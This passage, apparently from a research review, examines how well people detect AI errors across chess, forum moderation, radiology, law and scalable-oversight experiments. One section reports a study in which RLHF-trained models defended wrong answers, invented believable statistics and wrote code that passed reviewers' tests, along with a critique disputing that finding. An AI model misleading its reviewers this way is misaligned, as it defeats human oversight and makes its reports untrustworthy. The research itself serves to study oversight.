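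Lai and colleagues instead asked people to work out where an AI could be trusted before it went into use. Acting as moderators of an online forum, 240 crowd workers wrote keyword rules under which the AI's "toxic" label counted only if the comment contained one of the chosen words. Some worked with an AI trained on the forum's own comments, others with one trained on different data. In both cases, the rules raised precision, the share of comments marked as toxic that really were, above that of the AI alone. But with the AI trained on different data, the result was still worse than using simple keyword rules with no AI.

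### When a reliable AI becomes unreliable

An AI's accuracy can also fall while the task stays the same. Shaoshan Liu (not the Liu of the recidivism experiments) examined this in a preprint on resilience, which reanalyses five public datasets with 1,074 participants. The clearest case is a chess experiment that Chong and colleagues described in papers from 2022 and 2023. In each of 30 positions, the 100 participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. After the twentieth position, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

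In the group whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final choices were good moves in the ten positions before the change. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five positions, barely above the roughly 20% that someone would have scored by accepting every suggestion. It rose to 32.8% in the five after that. Of the 48 participants who had done well enough before the change for a comparison, four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level in those last five positions.

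Liu summarises such a decline by dividing performance in each period after the change by performance before it, then averaging the ratios. If someone does better in a period than before the change, that period counts as 1. The two periods give 20.8 ÷ 69.6 = 0.30 and 32.8 ÷ 69.6 = 0.47, so the group averaged about 38.5% of its earlier performance over the ten positions. This figure depends on the length of the test, and would have been higher if people had continued to improve over another twenty positions.

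The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop in quality, so the damage must have come from the advice. This would be expected if people had grown used to a dependable AI and were no quicker to doubt it than before. But people can also follow bad advice from an AI they have little experience with, and these scores alone do not show how much of the loss was due to habit.

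In two other datasets, the AI's accuracy did not change partway through. Its advice was right in 19 of 24 cases and wrong in the other five. In one dataset, 244 people without special expertise made judgements about art. On the five cases with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51.2% before they saw the advice to 34.0% afterwards. In the other, 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Their accuracy on the cases with wrong advice fell from 51.0% to 43.9%.

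The dermatology group lost seven points and the art group seventeen, from almost the same starting level. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the tasks differed and the dermatology participants also made less use of good advice. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the AI's correct answer in about 10% of cases, compared with 31% in the art study. They may have been less willing to change their minds in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

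A fourth dataset shows how easily one can blame the AI for a lack of skill. In it, 258 people planned trips in six versions of a task that differed in complexity and in the kind of uncertainty involved. When the advice was wrong, between 21% and 72% of final answers were correct, depending on the version. It looks as if bad advice did far more harm in some versions than in others. However, most of these differences were already there before anyone saw the advice, and on average accuracy slipped only from 47.3% to 45.7%. If a reviewer scores badly on an AI's errors in a new subject, the same comparison would show whether the AI misled her or whether she did not know the answer in the first place. (The fifth dataset concerns a logic tutorial, a form of training.)

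Liu had looked at all of these datasets while developing his measures, so the analyses are not independent tests of predictions made in advance. The drop in the chess data is too large for this to matter much. It matters more for the smaller contrasts, such as the one between art and dermatology.

### What errors in one task suggest about another

A reviewer who starts using a familiar AI in a new subject has to guess how well it will do there, often based only on her experience in the old subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such guesses. They collected 19,000 examples in which someone saw a language model answer a question correctly or incorrectly and then judged how it would do on another question. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests. People's guesses followed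 patterns consistent enough that a program could predict the guesses from the wording of the questions.

These patterns do not necessarily match what the models can do. An analyst who watches an AI explain a statistical test in a drug trial may conclude that it can surely add up a column of patient numbers, because a person who could do the one could do the other. People draw more such conclusions when the AI is more impressive. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models have fewer obvious gaps. The mismatch may have shrunk, or the remaining gaps may have become harder to guess.

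Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether an AI's errors in one task affect people's use of it in another. Their 611 online participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need, given the day's sunshine, temperature and wind speed. The formulas, which participants did not see, were:

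- easy crop: 40 + 0.1 × sunshine + 0.9 × wind
- hard crop: 40 + 0.15 × sunshine + 0.55 × temperature − 0.3 × wind

Each also included a random error. Participants were told that temperature does not matter for the easy crop and wind matters a lot, but they got no hint for the hard crop. They studied 20 past rounds, which showed the AI's predictions and errors for both crops, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In ten further rounds, which counted for a bonus, they entered their own prediction for each crop and decided whether to use the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it.

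In the groups compared here, the AI predicted the easy crop as well as anyone could. Participants handed over 46% of their easy predictions when the AI was also that good at the hard crop, and 35% when it made large mistakes on the hard crop. In another pair of groups, where the random error was usually zero but occasionally large, the share fell from 52% to 41%. Participants' own predictions for the easy crop were typically off by eight or nine units and the AI's by about three or less, so they lost money by keeping the task to themselves, and the AI's mistakes on the hard crop were no reason to do so.

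When the AI made its errors on the easy crop, participants could become more willing to use it for the hard one, where it was still excellent. A general loss of trust would have had the opposite effect. People seem to compare an AI's performance across tasks in some way, so knowing whether a reviewer has seen the AI fail isn't enough to predict how she will treat it in a new subject.

Language models may write a competent legal summary and then miscount the letters in a word, a pattern of failure that people find strange. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people hold mistakes on easy tasks against an AI more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The diagrams ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes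 with a fork. The tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

Afterwards, participants could bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

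People reacted to errors, but not strongly. An attempt that pays 50 cents is worth 45 cents if it succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time. Taken at face value, going from one error to five should therefore have lowered bids by 20 cents, but they fell by six. Some participants may have bid little even for an accurate tool because they doubted their ability to write the descriptions it needed. Low bids from cautious people would also narrow the range. Even so, a reviewer who reacts this weakly would take far too long to adjust to an AI that has become unreliable.

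Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear effect because earlier experiments had found that people rate a system as less accurate if it fails at something described as easy. They designed the study to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. They also suspect that people don't mind an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern, and here they could easily see that the tool failed on either the simple diagrams or the complicated ones. Reviewers of reports or computer code would seldom see such an obvious pattern.

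In all three studies, people had no output in front of them when they decided whether to use an AI or predicted how it would perform. A reviewer can inspect the output, although her expectations may influence how closely she does so.

### Updates that move the errors

Given time and feedback, people can learn where a particular AI fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this with a simulated AI in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019). (The 2026 paper with language models as overseers is a different work with the same main title.) Participants watched objects of various shapes, colors and sizes pass along an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to class it as defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and asking for the right answer earned nothing. The rule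 for what counted as defective was random, so participants could learn only when to doubt Marvin, not how to do the task themselves.

Participants did learn when Marvin, the AI, was wrong, though often in a roundabout way. One participant's Marvin was always wrong about small circles. After some losses, she stopped accepting its advice on small red circles. She kept losing money on small blue ones until she stopped accepting its advice on those too, then slipped up again on a red one. She took about 45 rounds to realise that color didn't matter. People earned more when one simple rule described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two. The researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter of participants to exclude people who were not trying, so the typical person may learn more slowly than the results suggest. Participants also found out after each round whether Marvin was right, which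 few reviewers at work do.

This kind of knowledge can hurt users when a developer updates the AI. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles and that Marvin is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A participant who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Marvin now gets small circles right but is wrong about ten large squares. If the participant sticks to her rule, she rejects the correct advice on small circles and accepts the wrong advice on the ten squares. Her earnings fall to $1.20, less than the $2.00 she would have made by accepting every recommendation.

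In another 2019 paper, on updates in human-AI teams, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who work with it less successful, if it introduces errors where they had learned to trust it. They called an update compatible if it avoids such errors, and proposed training AI systems with a penalty for them. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how accurate the new version is and which kinds of output it gets wrong that the old one got right.

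### The same reviewer in two subjects

No experiment appears to have measured how well a group of reviewers detects an AI's errors in one field and then tested the same people in another. The closest is a pilot study by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which 15 students worked on both the pretrial and the biography task, in random order, and described their reasoning aloud. They felt more confident about the biographies, which they could relate to, and thought the defendants' profiles lacked crucial information. But the researchers used the pilot to collect comments and improve the interface, and did not compare the students' accuracy in the two tasks. In the main experiments, each person could take part only once.

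The farming experiment by Erlei and colleagues also had each participant work on two tasks, with good guidance for one and none for the other. For the easy crop, 40% had a fair amount or a lot of confidence in their own predictions, compared with 13% for the hard crop. This suggests that people can notice when they know less, at least when they do the two tasks side by side and have just had feedback on both. An analyst who moves from emissions tables to drug trials has neither advantage. The experiment also cannot show whether old habits help or get in the way, because no participant brought years of experience with one crop to the other.

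For now, the main substitute is to compare people who know a subject with people who do not. But a complete beginner lacks habits, such as tracing a figure back to its source, that an experienced analyst would still have when reviewing drug trials for the first time.

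## Experiments with reviewers who lack the subject knowledge

An analyst who has never read a drug trial can still look things up. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more knowledgeable than their supervisors, have tested how much this helps. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to check an AI's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. Most had no background in the subjects. They spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, or about 16 hours per person.

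### Three ratings for each answer

The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. One asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The AI, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, explained that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* to scream, and chose the sentence with *klaku*.

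Experts verified the correct answers, and the researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them by pasting the text into a search engine. They chose the questions so that the AI answered 36 of the 48 correctly. Participants knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure in detail. Participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was, and did so at three points:

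1. after reading the question, when someone with no idea would choose 50%
2. after reading the AI's answer and reasoning, but before looking anything up
3. after the online research, during which they were not allowed to use other AI tools

Before giving their second rating, half of the participants also received guidance written by the same AI. The AI listed six questions they could research to check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the list gave high priority to looking up *klaku* and *krixa*, and low priority to checking for idioms.

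An answer counted as correct if the final rating put more than 50% on the right option. Participants without guidance got 74% right and those with guidance 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have got 75%.

Participants may still have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree. A participant who rejects four of the 12 wrong answers and four of the 36 correct ones has a hit rate of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 11% and a d′ of about 0.8. Her accuracy is still 75%, the same as if she had accepted every answer, because she rejects one correct answer for each error she catches. The average participant must have rejected about as many correct answers as wrong ones, so sixteen hours of research brought no gain in accuracy.

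The researchers averaged the ratings as log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale on which 50% is 0 and 75% is about 1.1. Converted back into percentages, the average confidence in the correct answer was roughly as follows:

| | Before the AI's answer | After reading it | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 53% | 63% | 79% |
| With guidance | 54% | 64% | 76% |

Research seems to have helped more than the AI's answer did. But this measure also rises if people trust the AI more, because the AI is usually right. Someone who put 75% on each of its answers would score 63%, and someone who put 99% on each, without doing any research, would score 91%.

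After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Based on the published averages, a participant without guidance who started at 50% would have ended up about 88% sure of the AI's correct answers and 78% sure of its wrong ones. Guidance lowered confidence in the correct answers but did not limit the rise in confidence in the wrong ones.

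### When finding nothing counts as support

Many participants also explained that they believed the AI because they found nothing that contradicted it. One person, who had used the guidance on a medical question, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and wrongly concluded that the AI must be right. Another wrongly decided that a piece of evidence was admissible in court after seeing "no reasoning that pointed to Option B". A third could not work out a legal question and chose the AI's wrong answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

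Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the research would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Let r be the share of the AI's answers that are right and s the chance that research exposes a wrong one. Assuming that research never seems to contradict a right answer, the chance that an answer is right when nothing speaks against it is

r ÷ [r + (1 − r) × (1 − s)]

If r is 75%, a surgeon who would spot 80% of the wrong answers about surgery can be 94% sure of an answer that passes her check. A freelancer who would spot only 10% of them should be 77% sure, about 2 percentage points more than before she checked. Participants seem to have trusted their own searches as if they caught errors at a rate closer to the surgeon's.

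Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who had read the AI's answer may have become surer of it whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, an answer about a contract can state three legal rules accurately but reach the wrong conclusion by misapplying a fourth. A reader who confirms the first three rules has learned little about whether the conclusion is right.

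Participants did not weigh their research properly, because someone who did would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as she learned more. But confirmation bias is only one possible reason. The person who sided with the AI for lack of anything better may have searched fairly, found nothing she understood and relied on the AI's reputation. To measure how much harm came from seeing the answer first, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some participants to do their research before seeing it.

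The nearest thing to such a comparison is a separate group of ten people who did the same research without ever seeing the AI's answers. As a group, they got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Two of them got 88% and 90%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two got 50% and 58%. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

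If people can reach 73% accuracy on their own, their conclusions could be used to check the AI's. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, answers on which the two agreed would be right 89% of the time, and the disagreements would include 73% of the AI's errors and 27% of its correct answers. These figures are probably too optimistic, because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes, as they did about older defendants in the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan. But a reviewer who adopts the AI's answer before starting her research cannot provide even an imperfect check.

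### Guidance from the AI being checked

The guidance may have failed partly because it was not very good. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the 12 questions that the AI had got wrong, together with its suggestions for checking each answer. The experts thought that 39% of the suggestions, and only 55% of those the AI had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the extended version, they rated 10 of 18 suggestions useful for surgery but only 4 of 18 for Lojban.

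Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, so participants could in principle have found the errors. But with six suggestions and 20 minutes, they had just over three minutes for each. One participant described checking the list against the AI's answer and accepting the answer if everything matched. This method can miss errors that the list doesn't cover. The same AI had produced both the wrong answer and the list, so the list may have left out the point the AI got wrong.

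Among the first 67 participants, who earned a flat $17.50 per question, guidance even seemed to lower accuracy, from 74% without it to 72% with it. The remaining 39 could also earn $15 for nearly every question they got right, and they could stop early once they were as sure as they expected to get. Their accuracy was 75% with guidance and 74% without, a difference well within chance. Because the pay and the instructions changed together, and the later group was smaller, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the bonus. People offered the bonus still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

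### Arguments for both answers

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to counter confirmation bias more directly. The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had proposed in 1984 that people judge more fairly if they deliberately consider the opposite of what they believe. Recchia's team therefore had an AI write an argument for each of the two answers and showed both arguments to half of the participants.

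The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions, one from each subject. Instead of researching online, they chatted with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, typically for about seven minutes per question. When asked directly, the model was right about three of each person's four questions.

Before the chat, participants got 55% right, slightly better than guessing. Afterwards, those who had not seen the arguments got 69%, reliably worse than the model's 75%. Those who had seen them got 73%, close enough to the model's score that the difference could be due to chance.

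The arguments helped where the model was wrong and did no measurable harm where it was right. But the researchers had not planned to analyse the wrong answers separately, and the groups did not differ reliably in overall improvement. People who read both arguments also became less sure of the model's answers in general. Since the model was mostly right, their probability estimates were less accurate on average than the other group's.

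Across both groups, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) in which the model's direct answer was wrong. But the transcripts and notes that Recchia and colleagues read suggest that people detected fewer errors than this. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, so participants only had to believe it. Another 12 correct answers were unrelated to checking the model or involved no useful information from it. For example, some of these participants seem to have clicked the opposite of what they meant.

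That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, in which people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the solution together from its replies. GPT-3.5 often gave different answers when people rephrased a question. Reviewers would have fewer contradictions to notice with a model that is consistently wrong.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Earlier results had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable language model, this one built by Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question,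 which was not enough time to read the story. All questions were multiple choice with four options.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. The results come from only four people per test, because the researchers removed the best of the five participants in each of the two tests. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they did not fit an experiment about people who know less than the AI. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which few reviewers at work do. This does not seem to explain the gain, since accuracy with the model was only 0.7 points higher in the second half of the questions than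 in the first.

Access to the model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. When the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answers were right only 81% of the time.

Participants said they tested the model by asking it for particular facts before asking for an answer, putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. If this questioning produced the gain, it would be good news for reviewers who don't know the subject.

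Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. Participants were most accurate when they had not consulted the model. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

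A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Assume that participants knew some of the MMLU answers and guessed at random on the others. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they had relied on the model for the other 57%, and it was right about 57.2% of those, they would have scored

43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%

This is almost exactly what participants achieved with the model's help. The match is this close partly by luck, since people often half-know an answer and better prompting made the model more accurate. Still, participants could have made the whole gain without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning.

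The transcripts do not prove that participants worked this way. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the two could occur together even if the conversations helped. Participants also sent several messages even before correct answers, while someone who simply defers needs to ask only once.

The strategy also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where the length of the conversation made no difference. Nobody could know the answers without reading the story. People asked the model for quotations or distinctive words and searched for them in the text. An analyst who has the original report can check an AI's figure in much the same way, if she understands what she finds.

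A reviewer who answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest catches errors only on questions they could have answered alone. As AI systems improve, fewer of their errors will be on such questions. The example below starts with roughly the situation on MMLU, then adds two hypothetical, better AI systems. In each case, the reviewer knows 43 of 100 answers.

| | AI as on MMLU | Better AI | Much better AI |
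|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors on questions the reviewer knows | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| AI errors on other questions | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| Reviewer's hit rate | 42% | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 57% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the reviewer with the AI | 75% | 91% | 95% |

Accuracy with the reviewer rises as the systems improve, but the share of errors she catches falls from two-fifths to none. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see steady progress. With the best system, she only passes on its answers, so she would also pass on any new errors it made on questions she cannot answer.

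Moving to a new subject can have the same effect immediately, because it reduces the reviewer's knowledge without reducing the AI's errors. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment got 55% of two-option questions right before the chat, so by the same reasoning they knew only about 10% of the answers. They would still have scored 77.5%, more than either group achieved, if they had answered those questions themselves and deferred to the AI on the rest. They scored lower because they rejected too many correct AI answers on questions they could not judge.

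### Models trained on human approval

Training may also make errors harder to notice. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model to raise its predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, this process may favour outputs that contain them.

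*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people catch errors made by two small language models. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run tests. These reviewers had the relevant skills but little time, and the passages were new to them.

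Training raised the share of outputs that reviewers approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share that was actually correct hardly changed. The reviewers' hit rates fell sharply:

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 53.3% | 29.8% |
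| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the three to five tests that a reviewer thought to run. Reviewers used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly more time on programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

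These findings are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

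The drop in hit rates still shows that time-limited reviewers can miss far more errors when the errors are more convincing. Whether ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing is unsettled, and these figures are not a sound estimate of how much harder today's models are to review.

### Two options, an older model and simple aids

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the aids and settings they tested. Their questions always had two options, one of which was right, so participants had a specific alternative to compare with the AI's answer. An analyst checking an emissions figure of 41,200 tonnes has no such alternative and must think of possible mistakes herself. But she can trace the figure to a page in a report, whereas a legal or surgical question may require combining several sources. Errors in the AI's answers could therefore have been easier or harder to find than they are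 at work.

The experiment with GPT-4 also cannot show whether reviewers would catch a larger or smaller share of a newer model's errors. A newer model would get more of these questions right, and the rarity of errors by itself tends to make people miss a larger share of them. The remaining errors might also be subtler. But a newer model might write better guidance, which could help reviewers.

The aids were very simple, either a list of things to look up or one argument for each side. Multi-round debates between AI systems, or critiques written by a separate AI, might work better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an aid of this kind had helped human judges do better than judges who read only a leading model's answer and its argument for it.

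The results also don't show how much subject knowledge would have helped. In the main experiment, people with professional experience in medicine or law were not reliably more confident in the correct answers than other participants. But there were few of them, and the analysis covered their ratings across all 48 questions. If a nurse did better than others on surgery but not on contracts or Lojban, her advantage would have been hard to see.

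## Experiments with professionals shown wrong AI outputs

Experiments that show professionals wrong AI outputs from their own field should make any advantage from knowing the field easier to see. Only the AI system is new to these reviewers, so the results help show whether knowing a field makes up for not knowing the system.

### Radiologists and a misleading category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

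| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Sensitivity d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. When a suggestion was right, a radiologist who chose any other category raised a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. When a suggestion was wrong, rejecting it counted as a hit even if the radiologist then chose another wrong category, so the hit rate was at least as high as the accuracy.

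The very experienced radiologists rejected far more of the wrong suggestions than the inexperienced ones did, without rejecting more of the right ones, so they were not just more suspicious in general. The inexperienced radiologists may have been unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. But even the very experienced group chose the right category in fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

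The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% is the difference between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did on its own. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings without AI. If very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25. A baseline would also have shown whether the 12 mammograms were unusually difficult.

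The figures are also weak evidence of how many errors radiologists make in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group gave about 11 fewer correct ratings per 100 mammograms than it would have with perfect suggestions. If 3% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the loss would be about one per 100.

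Radiologists could accept a larger or smaller share of wrong suggestions at work than they did in the experiment. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a radiologist who has seen a system get thousands of mammograms right has more reason to trust it than one who has seen ten. But radiologists may look harder when a patient could die of a missed cancer.

Results from actual screening are more favourable. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez summarises, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two readers. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the rate of cancers detected between screening rounds was no worse. But the trial measured the result of the whole process, and radiologists can find more cancers overall while still missing many that the AI misses.

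In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time. The AI had failed to mark anything, and the readers seem to have searched less thoroughly as a result. The researchers deliberately included many such errors, so the figures do not estimate how often this happens at work.

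Experienced readers may cope better when an AI marks something that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on brain scans. The AI wrongly marked some harmless features, such as a natural widening where one artery branches off another. On scans with these false marks, the share of ratings that correctly called the scan unremarkable changed as follows:

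| Readers | Without AI | With false marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks had no visible effect on the very experienced readers, whereas wrong BI-RADS categories misled very experienced radiologists more than half of the time. One possible reason is that a mark points to a specific spot, which a reader who has learned what a harmless widening looks like can inspect and dismiss. A category sums up the whole image, so it gives the reader nothing specific to check. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with finding abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis, but no study in the review tested it. The aneurysm experiment had only nine readers, so its results could also reflect the habits of two or three people.

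### Radiographers and an AI that met unfamiliar images

In these experiments, the researchers planted the errors or picked the cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI that they had trained on a large public collection of X-rays of arms and hands. It performed well on other images from that collection but correctly diagnosed only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. It was 99.3% confident in one of its nine wrong diagnoses.

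In 2021, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones took part online. Each received three of the 21 examinations at random. They judged whether each image showed an abnormality, first from the image alone and then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Finally, they judged the whole examination after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence.

| | AI right: before → after | AI wrong: before → after |
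|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 49.2% → 62.6% | 62.3% → 57.5% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall, by 9.6 among students and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers. These falls are much smaller than the differences in the mammography experiment, but Rainey and colleagues compared people's final judgements with their own earlier ones, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice.

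The procedure may also have protected participants from the AI's errors. They gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they had not first been shown a run of correct answers that could have built their trust. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because their trust ratings fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, although nobody told them which diagnoses were right.

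The AI's errors were also unusually easy for people to catch. Before seeing its diagnoses, participants judged 62% of the images correctly in examinations the AI got wrong and 49% in examinations it got right. People and the AI tended to make different mistakes, unlike in the experiments with defendants.

Because there were only two possible diagnoses, disagreeing with the AI's diagnosis amounts to flagging it as wrong. Qualified radiographers flagged 64% of the wrong diagnoses and 35% of the right ones (a d′ of about 0.8), while students flagged 49% and 43% (a d′ of about 0.2). The difference resembles the one between very experienced and less experienced mammogram readers.

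But this evidence is weak. Students made only 53 final judgements of wrong AI diagnoses, and radiographers made only 39. Neither the fall in accuracy nor the difference in accuracy between the two groups was among the study's statistically significant results. About 43% of participants used a phone, on which a fine fracture is hard to see, and only 3% had a screen made for diagnosis. The falls in accuracy might also understate the harm, because the "before" figures count judgements of single images, while the "after" figures count judgements made after participants had seen every image in an examination, which should have made the task easier.

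### Physicians who know that AI makes mistakes

The radiologists who accepted wrong categories may not have realised how fallible such a system could be. The physicians in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) should have known this, since all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, as Sánchez reports. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they liked. They were randomly assigned to see either unaltered suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

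Physicians who received faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received good ones. Medical knowledge and a general awareness that AI makes mistakes were therefore not enough to cancel the effect of bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced that effect, because every participant had taken it. As in the mammography experiment, which also compared good advice with bad, part of the difference may be due to the good advice helping.

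Professionals can also rely too little on AI. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to the 2023 model GPT-4, diagnosed difficult cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by following it more often. Nobody measured why they didn't. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

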